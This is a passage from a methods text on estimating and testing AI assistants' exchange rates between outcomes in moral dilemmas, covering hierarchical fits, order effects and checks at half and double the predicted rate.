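Suppose M is 3 doublings, or eight people, and w is 1. An estimate of m̂_d = 6, or 64 people, with a standard error of 1 moves to 4.5, or 23 people. With the standard error of 0.117 from the running example, it moves only to 62 people. A dilemma with separated answers gets a finite slope because the other dilemmas show which slopes are typical.

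The drawback is that the fit treats all the dilemmas as similar. If the assistant never reveals medical secrets, whatever the stake, the other dilemmas still pull the estimate for that dilemma towards a typical rate. Dilemmas like this need to be treated separately.

The hierarchical fit can also test whether common values are adequate. Suppose the researcher combines four kinds of secret with four kinds of harm and writes the 50 percent points as

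m_ij = u_i − v_j + e_ij

where u_i is the importance of secret i, v_j is the severity of harm j, both in doublings, and e_ij is what remains for that combination. The u and v terms have seven free parameters for 16 dilemmas. If e_ij has a standard deviation of 0.2 doublings, rates calculated from the common values are typically off by about 15 percent. If the standard deviation is 2 doublings, they are typically off by a factor of four, and the researcher should report the individual curves instead.

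### Posing the trade-off at the predicted rate

The simplest test of a fitted exchange rate is to offer the model that trade. If a pooled fit values one confidence at eight nights in hospital, the researcher can run the dilemma at N = 8, in both orders, and check whether the answers split evenly. If the assistant reveals the confidence in 88 percent of 200 runs, the split is far too uneven to be explained by sampling error. The log-odds are then 2.0, and at a slope of 1.48 per doubling, the actual 50 percent point is 1.35 doublings lower, at about N = 3.

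The researcher should also test half and double the predicted rate, because an even split at one stake could also come from an assistant that always picks the first option. If the prediction is right, the assistant should mostly keep the confidence at N = 4 and mostly reveal it at N = 16, whichever option comes first.

Mazeika and colleagues give an example of this pattern in which GPT-4o always answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, whichever option was listed first. It consistently took the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000, so its switching point lay between those sums. They present this as evidence that order effects reflect indifference, but some participants in the forum dispute over forced choices contested that reading.

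They don't report the same test for their exchange rates. For GPT-4o, the test would be to offer it a choice between saving ten people in the United States and saving one person in Japan, then repeat the question with five and 20 Americans. They note that the model may deny any such preference when asked outright, but that is a statement about its values rather than a choice. If GPT-4o saved the ten Americans every time, the rate of ten would be wrong for that choice, even if the model favoured the Japanese person one for one.

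Whether larger amounts of a good get higher fitted values is worth checking before testing any rate. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) runs this check on fits with 136 to 168 outcomes per domain by correlating the number of people or animals saved with the fitted value. If the correlation is weak, the curves have no reliable growth rate and the exchange rates mean little. The study also counts each unusable reply as half a vote for each option, which, like parsing errors, makes preferences look weaker than they are.

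If the predicted rate is too large for a believable dilemma, such as 22,026 people per confidence, the researcher can test the largest believable number. If the assistant still keeps the confidence in both orders, the researcher can then report just that the rate is above that number.
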